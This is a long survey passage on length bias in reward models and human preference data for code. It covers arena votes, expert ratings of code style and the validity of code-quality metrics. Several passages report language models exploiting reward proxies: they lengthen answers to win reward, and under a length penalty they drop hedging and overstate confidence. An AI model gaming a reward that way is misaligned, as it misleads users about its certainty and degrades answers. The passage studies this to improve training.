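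These runs differed in more than their reward models. Each used its own set of prompts, and the English run lasted 430 steps, against 90 and 100 for the other two, though with a lower learning rate. The longer training may explain some of the extra length, but the reward models also behave differently when tested directly. When both answers were concise, the English reward model picked the right one 84.6 per cent of the time, but this fell to 59.8 per cent when the wrong answer was verbose. The multilingual reward model's accuracy fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent.

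Wang and colleagues report separate scores for coding prompts, but not separate lengths. The English reward model raised the WildBench coding score from 51.7 to 62.0, the largest gain of the three. An automated judge gives these scores, so some of the gain may reflect the judge's bias toward long replies.

Wang and colleagues attribute the preference for long replies partly to a lack of expertise. Background and tips help beginners most, and the general group may have included many beginners. This explanation is plausible for a question about ABC notation, but it doesn't fit the code group, which had the largest length gap even though its annotators had professional software experience. The STEM group, whose annotators had degrees, also had a larger gap than the general group. The comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise, because the groups judged different prompts, the code group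 had extra instructions about comments, and a different company recruited the multilingual annotators. Still, professional software experience did not make annotators choose shorter replies, at least under those instructions.

### Giving length its own model

If a reward model learns length because length is easy to learn, one remedy is to have a second model learn it instead. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model alongside a 560-million-parameter one. They added noise to the small model's input, which obscures the meaning of the text but leaves its length visible. They multiplied the two models' predictions during training and afterwards used only the large model to give rewards.

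Suppose the small model gives 3 to 1 odds in favour of the longer answer and the large model gives even odds. Their combined prediction is 75 per cent for the longer answer. If the longer answer won, the loss is only 0.29 and the large model learns little from the pair. If the shorter one won, the loss is 1.39, and the large model has to learn to predict the choice from something other than length. The length term in Park and colleagues' regularised DPO works in much the same way.

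Shen and colleagues found that, on dialogue data, training with an ordinary reward model lengthened one model's answers by 34 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the corrected reward model. Human evaluators preferred the corrected version to ordinary PPO 57 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. For two other starting models, the ordinary reward model lengthened answers by only 2 and 7 per cent, so there was little to correct. The experiments did not include a separate test on code.

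### The same answer under two requests

Counterfactual pairs differ in only one feature. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used such pairs for both training and testing in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. Their data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of general conversations, and they reported no separate results for code.

In the first test, prompts were replaced with the words "empty prompt" or with a prompt from another conversation, and ordinary reward models still picked the same answer in more than 85 per cent of pairs. Next, GPT-4o rewrote each test pair in two ways that kept the meaning, once with the preferred answer longer and once with it shorter. On these rewritten pairs, ordinary reward models were right only 54 to 61 per cent of the time.

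Their training method keeps the answer fixed and changes the request. Suppose the request is "Explain what a hash table is", the preferred answer is 150 words long, and the rejected one is 80. Adding "in 100 words or less" makes the preferred answer too long, so the reward model learns to score it lower with the limit than without it. The rejected answer meets the limit, so the reward model learns to score it higher with the limit than without it. Because each comparison has the same answer on both sides, length alone can't decide the outcome, and the reward model has to check the length against what the user asked for.

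Both kinds of comparison are necessary. If every example shows a limit lowering the score, the reward model can learn to lower the score whenever a request has a limit. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy was 70 to 73 per cent with both kinds, but fell back to between 50 and 60 per cent with either kind alone. A small language model trained against one of these reward models wrote answers less than half as long as one trained against the ordinary reward model. Its win rate against the model it started from was 49 per cent, compared with 40 per cent under the ordinary reward model.

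Cai and colleagues also adapted the method to DPO. In their tests, the length-regularised DPO of Park and colleagues gave longer answers than ordinary DPO on two base models but shorter answers on two instruction-tuned models.

This approach could suit code because it doesn't treat length as an error. A user may want a quick ten-line script or a library function with full documentation. But these experiments limited the total number of words in an answer. A version for code would need separate limits for the program and the explanation. Otherwise, a model could meet the limit by cutting whichever was easier to cut.

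### Removing length from inside a reward model

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of answer length in the internal activations of five reward models. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes while reading an answer. The researchers built triplets of answers to grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each triplet has a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length (184 words), and a verbose correct answer (477 words), which a language model produced by rewriting the concise one with more explanation. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

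To find the direction that stands for length, they averaged the activations for the verbose correct answers, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to length one. Calling this direction p and the activations for a new answer h, the correction is

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

In a toy case where p is (1, 0) and h is (3, 2), p · h is 3 and the corrected activations are (0, 2). The final layer then computes the reward from the corrected activations, and the reward model needs no retraining.

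The table gives the percentage of triplets in which each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one:

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose correct answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
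| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, favors longer answers. It could not distinguish concise correct answers from wrong ones, and its high score on verbose answers disappeared after the correction. The four newer reward models have the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and these models now often score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Penalizing padding is reasonable, since the verbose rewrites added little that a reader needed, but it should not outweigh correctness.

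The correction did little harm elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. When Fein and colleagues used the corrected reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to new GSM8K problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

The length triplets contain no code. It would be easy to build similar triplets for programs, each with a short correct function, a padded correct one and a short one that fails its tests. They would show whether reward models that have learned to penalize long answers also score short broken programs above long working ones.

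### When the correction goes too far

A reward model's bias towards brevity can carry over into the language model. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on WebGPT with two existing corrections for length bias: the balanced data of Singhal and colleagues, and ODIN, which scores length and quality separately and uses only the quality score as the reward. They compared these with an ordinary reward model and their own adaptive method. Before reinforcement learning, the language model's answers averaged 198 tokens.

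| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Tokens after training | Win / tie / loss against ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 | 25 / 30 / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 | 28 / 41 / 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 | 37 / 35 / 28% |

Both existing corrections removed the correlation between reward and length but made the reward model less accurate, and language models trained with the corrected reward models lost more comparisons than they won. Balancing did the most damage and left answers much shorter than they were before training. GPT-4o judged the comparisons and may favour longer answers, but that can't explain the fall in accuracy, which Bu and colleagues measured against human choices.

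The adaptive method adds a component that uses the prompt to set a weight, a, for length, so the reward becomes quality + a × length score. Suppose a long answer scores 0.3 lower on quality and 1.0 higher on length than a short one. For a request to explain something to a beginner, a might be 0.8, and the long answer's reward would be 0.5 higher. For a narrow factual question, a might be 0.1, and the long answer's reward would be 0.2 lower.

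Bu and colleagues also report that the existing corrections failed more often on "length-sensitive" pairs, but this is weaker evidence of overshooting because they sorted the pairs by the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. If the longer answer wins in most pairs of one group, any reward model that stops relying on length will do worse on that group, even if it has become fairer. The main experiments use no dataset of programming questions, and Stack appears only as a check on whether the method works on other data.

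Balancing for length helped on Stack in Singhal and colleagues' experiments but hurt on WebGPT here. Removing the length signal seems to work when the preference data contains another signal that the reward model can learn. Whether comparisons of programs would contain one probably depends on how often the raters run the code or read it closely.

### When another feature takes over

A length penalty can also control length as intended and still do harm, as it did in the trivia experiment of Lamparth and colleagues. They call one form of this problem reward bias substitution, in which the penalty stops longer answers from earning more reward, and training raises the reward through another feature that tends to accompany length.

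The strongest length penalty tested cut answers from 204 tokens to 170, averaged over four runs. Trivia accuracy fell from 56 to 41 per cent and stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. Hedging makes answers longer and also tends to lower reward model scores, so training with a length penalty discourages it in two ways.

The experiment measured no programs, where a penalty on tokens could remove comments, descriptive names or input checks along with real redundancy.

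Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal this failure. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test results, and differ only in the starting language model. After training, one case succeeds without side effects, one improves quality but shifts another bias, one shifts a bias without improving quality, and one only lowers quality. The outcome depends on which features vary together in the answers that the starting model writes, and a fixed test set doesn't contain those answers.

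One published correction adjusts rewards according to length. Across all prompts in the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling compare answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this new bias was larger than the original one. On GSM8K, the correction lowered one reward model's best-of-n accuracy by 3.6 points.

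Lamparth and colleagues argue that to certify a correction, developers need to train or select with the corrected reward model, then measure both the quality of the answers and other features that might have shifted, such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on reducing bias in preference training reported all of this.

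## Human choices: what programmers prefer when shown two programs

The largest public records of human preferences come from arenas, websites that send a user's prompt to two anonymous language models, show both answers and ask the user which is better. Arena users bring their own questions and follow no written guidelines, unlike the hired annotators behind HelpSteer3-Preference, who chose longer replies to coding prompts. Arena operators rank the language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one strength for each language model instead of one score for each answer. A language model that wins votes by writing more therefore rises in the ranking, whether or not the extra text is useful.

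### Adding length to the ranking formula

Operators use style control to remove that advantage. It adds the measured differences between two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …)

s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. Each d is the difference between the answers on one feature, such as length or amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. Each g is a weight that the regression estimates from the votes. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

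*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) traces the method to the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval used in the SimPO experiments. Like the 2020 study of Reddit summaries, that version estimates win rates at equal length. In 2024, researchers at LMArena, a large English-language arena, adapted the idea to the Bradley-Terry model and controlled for formatting as well as length.

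If the weight on length is 0.08 and two models are equally strong, the model whose answer is one standard deviation longer wins 52 per cent of the time. On the usual ranking scale, where 400 points correspond to tenfold odds, a model that always wrote that much more than its rivals would gain about 14 points, which style control subtracts.

### What 137,000 votes show about length

The weight of 0.08 is the one that Zilinskas and colleagues estimated for Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They analysed 137,293 French-language votes, leaving out ties, and measured only the text on screen when the user voted. Most of it was prose. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for each standard deviation of difference between the two answers:

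| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, and the regression divides the effect among these correlated features. The estimate for length is uncertain for the same reason. One of the language features is the share of distinct words in an answer, which falls automatically as text gets longer, so its estimate may include part of the effect of length.

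In the earlier calculation, even a 52 per cent preference was enough to lengthen answers by 0.8 standard deviations at β = 0.1. Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the difference in length between two answers rather than the length of one, which reduces the equivalent shift to about 0.6 if the two lengths vary independently.

The preference for length was much stronger among shorter answers, where an additional standard deviation of length was associated with 45 per cent higher odds of winning, compared with 6 per cent among answers longer than the median. Users seem to penalise answers that are too short more than they reward very long ones.

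There is less evidence for coding requests. Keyword rules sorted 9,749 of the votes into this group, but nobody has validated those rules on this data. Bold text raised a reply's odds of winning by 28 per cent and additional code blocks raised them by 13 per cent, but there is no separate estimate for length. A reply can have more code blocks because it contains more code or because it splits the same code into pieces.

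### Why the adjusted ranking is not the true one

On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control raised GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and lowered Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The style-controlled ranking is not necessarily the original ranking with the bias removed.

The regression cannot support that reading because it doesn't measure how many special cases an answer covers. Suppose better models cover more special cases, which makes their answers longer, and users vote for the coverage. The regression would attribute those votes to length, and style control would then remove strength that the model earned. The votes could look exactly the same if users simply like long answers. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models with higher ratings formatted their answers more heavily (a correlation of 0.60), which fits both explanations.

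Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether adjusting the ranking brings it closer to benchmarks that don't depend on votes, and found that it didn't. Across 38 models, the unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.70, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, although each difference was small enough to be due to chance. They recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings, and argue that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed could separate bias from quality.

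A length penalty fitted to arena data has the same problem, since it also removes whatever part of the association between length and preference that users had good reasons for.

### Choosing code inside an editor

At least for short pieces of code, the best evidence from programmers at work suggests that they prefer the longer version. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), a paper on training methods, instead assumes that people prefer concise code because it is easier to read and maintain.

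*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor that shows two completions, one above the other. Users press Tab to insert the top one or Shift+Tab to insert the bottom one, and the extension counts the keystroke as a vote. They can also ignore both and keep typing. Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. The median time to choose was seven seconds.

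These votes are unusually relevant because the output goes straight into the user's file with no surrounding chat, so its length is the length of the code, including any comments.

Chi and colleagues' main analysis covers the type of task, the programming language and the amount of surrounding code. In an appendix, they added completion length and response time to the Bradley-Terry model. Longer completions won more often, with a weight of 0.21 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.11 to 0.32. For comparison, the strongest and weakest of the ten models differed by 0.23. The paper doesn't specify how the difference in length was normalised, so the weight doesn't show how many votes an additional line would gain. The adjustment barely changed the ranking, and only a few neighbouring models in the middle swapped places.

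The votes are also noisy. Users chose the top completion 86 per cent of the time, even though the extension randomised the order. If some users always took the top completion and the rest chose on merit, splitting evenly between top and bottom, the first group would make up 72 per cent of the votes (0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86). The strongest model wins 56 per cent of all votes against the weakest, which would then mean winning about 70 per cent among the users who compared the code. Any preference for length would be similarly diluted. Chi and colleagues doubt that users pressed Tab automatically, since even those who chose the top completion took a median of six seconds. Those who chose the bottom one took a median of nine, and longer when the two completions were similar.

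Programmers who prefer longer completions may be choosing code that does more of the job rather than padding. If a user has typed the first line of a function, a completion that finishes it is more useful than one that stops after the opening check. The extension also limits completions to 20 lines by default, which rules out the sprawling programs that critics of AI code usually have in mind. The appendix doesn't separate out completions that do the same thing, so readers can't tell whether programmers preferred the added function or the length itself.

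*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people prefer shorter explanations in chat-based coding. Combined with the Copilot Arena result, this suggests that the same programmer could want more code but shorter explanations.

### When users can run both programs

People cannot reliably tell which of two programs works by reading them. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BIGCODEARENA*, an arena that runs both programs and shows the results side by side. Users can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code before they vote. The site waits until both programs have finished so that a faster model gains no advantage.

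BigCodeArena collected about 14,000 conversations with ten models in five months. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which the code had run. Web design was the most common topic, at 36 per cent, followed by problem solving and games. They used the votes to rank the models, then repeated the ranking on pairs with matching languages and execution environments, but did not adjust it for length.

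Length probably affects votes differently when users run the code. A user who is testing a photo gallery in the browser may never look at the source, so a redundant function or a duplicated block would not count against the model. An additional feature is visible at once, but it takes more code. Zhuo and colleagues noticed that most users asked for added features in later turns. These votes could therefore reward longer programs even if no voter cares about length, and would do little to reward tidier code.

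The platform also shapes the answers by instructing models to explain their solution and put the whole program in one file. A single file is convenient for running code in a browser, but a maintainer might well prefer a large program split into several files.

Two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 of the conversations and voted again without seeing the original choice. One matched the original vote 80 per cent of the time and the other 86 per cent, and they agreed with each other 83 per cent of the time. According to Zhuo and colleagues, the disagreements arose mainly where both programs ran but handled input, errors or interaction differently.

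### A controlled study of style

If both programs work, the choice between them depends on matters such as comments and structure. To study this choice, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem but differ along one of four axes. The 73 experts who rated the pairs had computer science degrees and a background in software engineering, and had passed a test that required them to tell the two sides of each pair apart without a mistake.

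| Axis | What differs between the two programs | Pairs | Mean difference between two experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting | Comment lines as a share of all lines | 765 | 1.93 |
| Modularity | Functions and modules per line of code | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity | How running time and memory grow with the input | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | A composite of style rules, line length, loops, comments and cyclomatic complexity | 442 | 1.49 |

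Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. They saw a description of how the programs differed, for example that one had minimal comments and the other extensive comments, and were asked which they would choose in daily work. In a pilot, annotators rated about 90 pairs an hour.

The complexity axis measures how running time grows with the size of the input, not how complicated the code looks. One pair compares bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, with merge sort, which splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. For a thousand items, bubble sort can need about 500,000 comparisons and a standard merge sort about 10,000. Merge sort therefore counts as less complex, although its code is longer and harder to follow. An expert who chooses merge sort is choosing speed, perhaps at the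 expense of simplicity. The two duplicate-removing functions from the first section would tie on this axis, because the running time of both grows in proportion to the length of the list.

Two of the axes affect length, though none of them is length itself. On average, the heavily commented version had a comment share 26 percentage points higher than the other version. A 20-line program with no comments would need seven added comment lines to reach a 26% share. Splitting a program into functions also usually adds lines.

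For these two axes, Mokhova and colleagues started with existing programs that had few comments or no functions, and used CodeGemma-7B, a small language model, to write the versions with more. They reviewed its output by hand, but some of the comments repeat what the code already makes plain. In a Fibonacci program, for example, the model wrote a comment above a two-line test to say that the function returns 0 if n is 1. An expert who rejects that version may dislike redundant comments and still want useful ones.

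### How far the experts disagreed

The paper's tables report how far the experts disagreed, but not which side they favoured on average. The disagreement was large. For commenting, two experts' ratings differed by 1.93 on average, almost the same as the 1.94 expected if each had rated the pair by rolling a fair die numbered 0 to 5.

The experts did not necessarily answer at random. If half of them always prefer comments and give ratings of 4 or 5, and the other half never do and give 0 or 1, the expected difference between two experts' ratings is 2.25, even though every expert is consistent. Checking whether each expert leans the same way from one pair of programs to the next could distinguish strong, opposite preferences from random answers, but the published averages don't show this.

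The lower figure for readability is also ambiguous. It may reflect real agreement about which program is easier to read, but differences also shrink when people avoid the ends of the scale. Two whole numbers picked at random from 1 to 4 would differ by 1.25 on average, less than the experts' 1.49. There was at least some agreement, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings of the readability pairs had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the experts' ratings, which would be very unlikely if the experts' ratings were noise.

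Mokhova and colleagues asked some experts who had only a slight preference to explain it. Their reasons often had little to do with the axis on which the programs differed. One pair consisted of a short function for the greatest common divisor and a longer one that also computes two unrequested coefficients. An expert chose the shorter function, reasoning that clarity and simplicity usually matter more in daily work when the program needs only the divisor. On another pair, which differed in running time, an expert chose by the quality of the comments. A third expert accepted the more intricate logic of merge sort because it would handle larger lists.

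Some of this disagreement comes from missing context. Before collecting the ratings, Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 working developers, who reported that all four choices depend on the requirements of a company or project. The raters had only a short problem description, so two raters could disagree and both be right if one imagined a throwaway script and the other a shared library.

Programmers mostly agree on the better program when the two visibly behave differently, as in BigCodeArena, but they agree much less when both work and differ in style. The tasks and scales in this comparison also differ. Preference data on working code may therefore contain a weaker common signal than data in which one program fails, and training on it risks fitting something else, such as length.

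### What models choose from descriptions and from code

Mokhova and colleagues also asked 13 language models to choose between two options, such as minimal and extensive commenting. They gave each model only descriptions of the options in one session and the programs themselves in a separate session. A consistent model should pick the program that matches the description it chose. The researchers then repeated the test with the options in the opposite order to check whether the model would still pick the same one.

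| Model | Program matched description | Same choice after swapping the order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 68% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 63% |

The 90 per cent match rate for Qwen3-8B is misleading. A model that always answers "A" will match its own description every time, but its choice will change whenever the options are swapped, and Qwen3-8B came close to this pattern. The three commercial models matched much less often than the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they tended to choose the program opposite to the description they had picked. When both choices were kept in one conversation, Claude's rate fell to 15 per cent and GPT-5 mini's to 21 per cent.

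The scores combine all four axes, so they don't show whether a model whose stated preference is for fewer comments picks the program with more. They suggest, though, that asking a model about its coding style is a poor way to predict how it will label preference data.

Five of the models then rated every pair on the experts' scale. Four of them used the ends of the scale far more than the experts did. GPT-5 mini's ratings had nearly the same overall spread as the experts', but its rating for an individual pair was still 1.85 points from the experts' average. That number isn't directly comparable with the experts' own disagreement of 1.74. An average of three ratings tends to fall near the middle of the scale, so a model can stay close to it by giving middling ratings, without predicting any expert's choice.

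Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 of the complexity pairs on which GPT-5 mini and at least one expert disagreed. The model sometimes chose slower code because it was short and looked simple. For example, it strongly preferred bubble sort to merge sort, a preference they consider brittle reasoning. But one of its objections to the merge sort was sound. The code repeatedly removed the first item of a Python list, which forces Python to shift all the others, so its worst-case running time grows with the square of the list's length, as bubble sort's does. The merge sort would still be much faster in practice.

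### What a quick vote leaves out

A vote cast after seven or even 40 seconds records how a program looks or runs at the time, but not what happens when somebody has to change it. Chi and colleagues suggest measuring code persistence, meaning how much of an accepted completion survives later editing, but leave that to future work.

The two functions from the first section show how the cost can fall on either side. Suppose that, a month later, the program has to treat "Apple" and "apple" as duplicates and keep whichever came first. In version B, the explicit loop, a programmer adds a line that converts each item to lower case and uses the result in the two places that involve `seen`. In version A, the obvious change is to build a dictionary from lower-case words to original words:

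```python
list({item.lower(): item for item in items}.values())
```

This line has a bug. When a key repeats, Python keeps the key's original position but replaces the value, so the list "Apple", "pear", "apple" becomes "apple", "pear". The shorter function was harder to change correctly.

Version B's check for `None` can also do harm. If a fault elsewhere loses a customer list, the check hides the loss, and the company may send out reports with no customers in them until somebody notices. A voter comparing A and B on a screen cannot know whether the check will help or do harm, and would need to know the surrounding program even to guess.

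### What an average preference hides

Mokhova and colleagues print one pair in full, the Fibonacci program with minimal comments and the same program with extensive comments. Two experts rated the pair 1, favouring minimal comments, and the third rated it 5, the strongest preference for extensive comments. The average of 2.33 corresponds roughly to a slight preference for minimal comments, though none of the three experts gave that rating.

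If the ratings are reduced to winners and losers, there are two votes against extensive comments and one for them. If two thirds of raters share the majority's preference, the amplification calculated earlier applies here too. At β = 0.1, a model that initially wrote each version half the time would end up writing extensive comments in about one in a thousand answers, even though a third of its users prefer them.

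## Studies of whether code-quality metrics measure quality

Programmers disagree about the quality of working code, and collecting their ratings is slow. A static analyzer is quick and gives the same program the same score every time, so its metrics are convenient for comparing models and as training rewards. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) applied analyzers to 65,663 Python programs from 73 models and found differences that correctness alone had missed, most clearly in maintainability. How much these differences matter depends on whether the metrics measure anything a reader or maintainer would notice.

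### What the metrics count

The simplest metric is lines of code. Many tools leave out blank lines and comments and call the result source lines, written L below.

Cyclomatic complexity, G, is the number of decision points plus one. According to *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the documentation for the Python analyzer Radon, each `if`, `for`, `while`, `except`, `and`, `or` and comprehension (a loop written inside a single expression) counts as one decision point.

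Halstead volume treats a program as a sequence of operators (keywords and symbols) and operands (names and values). If the sequence has N items in total and η different ones, then

V = N × log₂(η).

Picking one item from a vocabulary of η takes log₂(η) bits, so V estimates the information in the whole program.

The Maintainability Index combines these three numbers. In the version that Microsoft's Visual Studio uses,

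MI = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L) / 171,

with a minimum of zero. Higher values are supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain. The weights favour size heavily. Halving the number of lines adds 6.6 points, as much as removing 49 decision points.

SonarSource, the company behind the analyzer SonarQube, introduced Cognitive Complexity because it considered cyclomatic complexity a good guide to how hard code is to test, but not to how hard it is to maintain. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) summarises the metric's three rules. Shorthand that condenses several statements into one adds nothing to the score. Each break in the linear flow, such as a loop, a condition or a run of logical operators, adds 1. A loop or condition inside another adds 1 more for each level of nesting.

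A warning count is the number of rule violations an analyzer reports, sometimes divided by the number of lines. The count depends on which rules are switched on. By default, the Python analyzer Pylint warns that version A of the duplicate-removing function has no docstring, but many researchers switch off documentation rules, which removes this warning.

Learned readability scores come from a model fitted to people's ratings of code. Several of these models use logistic regression,

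P(readable) = sigmoid(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ),

where each x is a measured feature, such as line length or the number of comments, and each b is a weight estimated from the ratings.

### Scores for the two functions

The table gives scores for version A (the dictionary one-liner), version B (the explicit loop), B without the check for `None`, and the compressed loop from the first section, placed in its own function. The counts leave out B's docstring. Lower is better in every row except the Maintainability Index.

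| Metric | Version A | Version B | B without the `None` check | Compressed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source lines | 2 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Halstead volume | 55 | 217 | 176 | 143 |
| Maintainability Index | 81 | 61 | 64 | 74 |
| Cognitive Complexity | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Version A has the best score in every row, largely because it is short. Its Maintainability Index is 20 points higher than B's. Line count accounts for 15 of those points, Halstead volume for 4, and the number of decision points for less than 0.5.

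None of these formulas accounts for what the reader knows, so `dict.fromkeys` counts like any other call even if the reader has never seen the idiom. They also don't measure the quality of names. Replacing every variable name with a different single letter would leave the table unchanged, although Cursor found code with such names hard to read.

The compressed loop does the same job as the loop without the `None` check and is harder to follow, yet its Maintainability Index is 10 points higher. Its Cognitive Complexity is also lower, at 1 against 3, if the comprehension counts as shorthand. The plain loop scores better only on cyclomatic complexity, because the compressed version contains an `or`.

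Experiments suggest that compact Python can take more effort to read. In *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures*, da Costa and da Costa (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 undergraduates as they worked out what short programs would print. Two of the tasks, counting zeros and counting even numbers in a list, used either a `for` loop or a list comprehension. The students spent 62.5 per cent more time on the comprehension than on the loop, and their eyes often moved back and forth within the line. Radon adds one point of complexity for either construct. The students were novices reading programs of four to eight lines, so experienced programmers might show a smaller gap or none.

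Code that is harder to read can still be easier to change. *Automated Refactoring of Non-Idiomatic Python Code* (2025) summarises a controlled experiment in which participants generally found Python's functional constructs, including comprehensions, harder to understand than step-by-step code. But complex comprehensions were easier to modify than the equivalent loops, while complex lambdas (small unnamed functions) were harder.

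### Cognitive Complexity and 24,000 human evaluations

SonarSource's original evidence for Cognitive Complexity was that development teams accepted it. Teams on 22 open-source projects fixed the code it flagged often enough to give an acceptance rate of 77 per cent. This shows that developers act on the warnings, but they might also act on warnings from a poor metric.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested Cognitive Complexity against how well people understood code. They searched for published experiments in which people had read code, and obtained usable data from ten, with 427 snippets and about 24,000 individual evaluations. They correlated the snippets' Cognitive Complexity with the average result for each snippet, then combined the correlations across experiments.

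| Measure of understanding | Experiments | Snippets | Combined correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Rating of how easy the code is | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |

Readers took longer over snippets with high scores and rated them as somewhat harder, but got only slightly fewer answers right. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people make up for difficult code by spending more time on it. If so, time is a more sensitive measure of difficulty than correct answers, and the metric does reasonably well, although its correlation of 0.54 with time leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in time unexplained.

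Some of that correlation may be due to length. The analysis did not control for snippet length, and a longer snippet takes longer to read and usually has room for more loops and conditions. The snippets were also simple. In nine of the ten data sets, at least half of the snippets had a Cognitive Complexity of 4 or less, no higher than version B's.

Older metrics have done worse. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 metrics, including lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, with professional developers. Only one metric correlated even weakly with reading time, at 0.11. But when Trockman and colleagues reanalyzed the same data, they found that combinations of metrics had a small but significant relationship with understanding.

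### What remains after controlling for size

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) reports the largest test of structural metrics on AI-written code. It compares 787,562 human-written Python, Java and C functions from GitHub with AI implementations of the same functions. Three older language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-Coder, each wrote implementations from the functions' descriptions and signatures (their names and parameters).

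The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones and had a higher Maintainability Index in all three languages. In Python, the human functions averaged 12.8 lines and an index of 60.6, against 6.6 lines and 68.5 for the models' functions. Under the index's formula, the difference in lines alone would produce about 6 of those 8 points. Improta and colleagues therefore do not treat the higher index as a sign of better code. They think the models' functions are shorter because they leave out error handling, edge cases and parameter checks.

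Warnings about unused parameters fit that explanation. In C, DeepSeek-Coder's code had the highest Maintainability Index of any author's, at 68.2 compared with 52.1 for human code. It also had 87,606 warnings about unused parameters, compared with 17,435 for human code. The models received the parameters as part of the function signature, so an unused one suggests that the function is incomplete. The missing code raised both the warning count, which indicates faults, and the Maintainability Index, which is meant to indicate better code.

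Improta and colleagues then examined whether structural metrics predict how many warnings a function gets. They calculated each rank correlation twice, first as it stood and then with the number of lines held fixed. For human-written Java, the results were:

| Metric | Correlation with warnings | With lines held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | about 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Halstead volume | about 0.49 | 0.05 |
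| Maintainability Index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

Long functions have more places that can trigger a warning, which explains most of the original correlation. Security warnings were even less correlated with structure. With size held fixed, no metric had a correlation above 0.21 in either direction, for any language or author.

A few relationships remained. In C, functions with more parameters had more warnings about how they interact with other code, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.56 depending on the author. But analyzer warnings are only a rough proxy for quality, and some overlap with the metrics. For example, the Java analyzer has a rule against high cyclomatic complexity. The study did not measure how long people took to understand the functions, so it doesn't contradict the result for Cognitive Complexity and reading time.

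### Learned readability models

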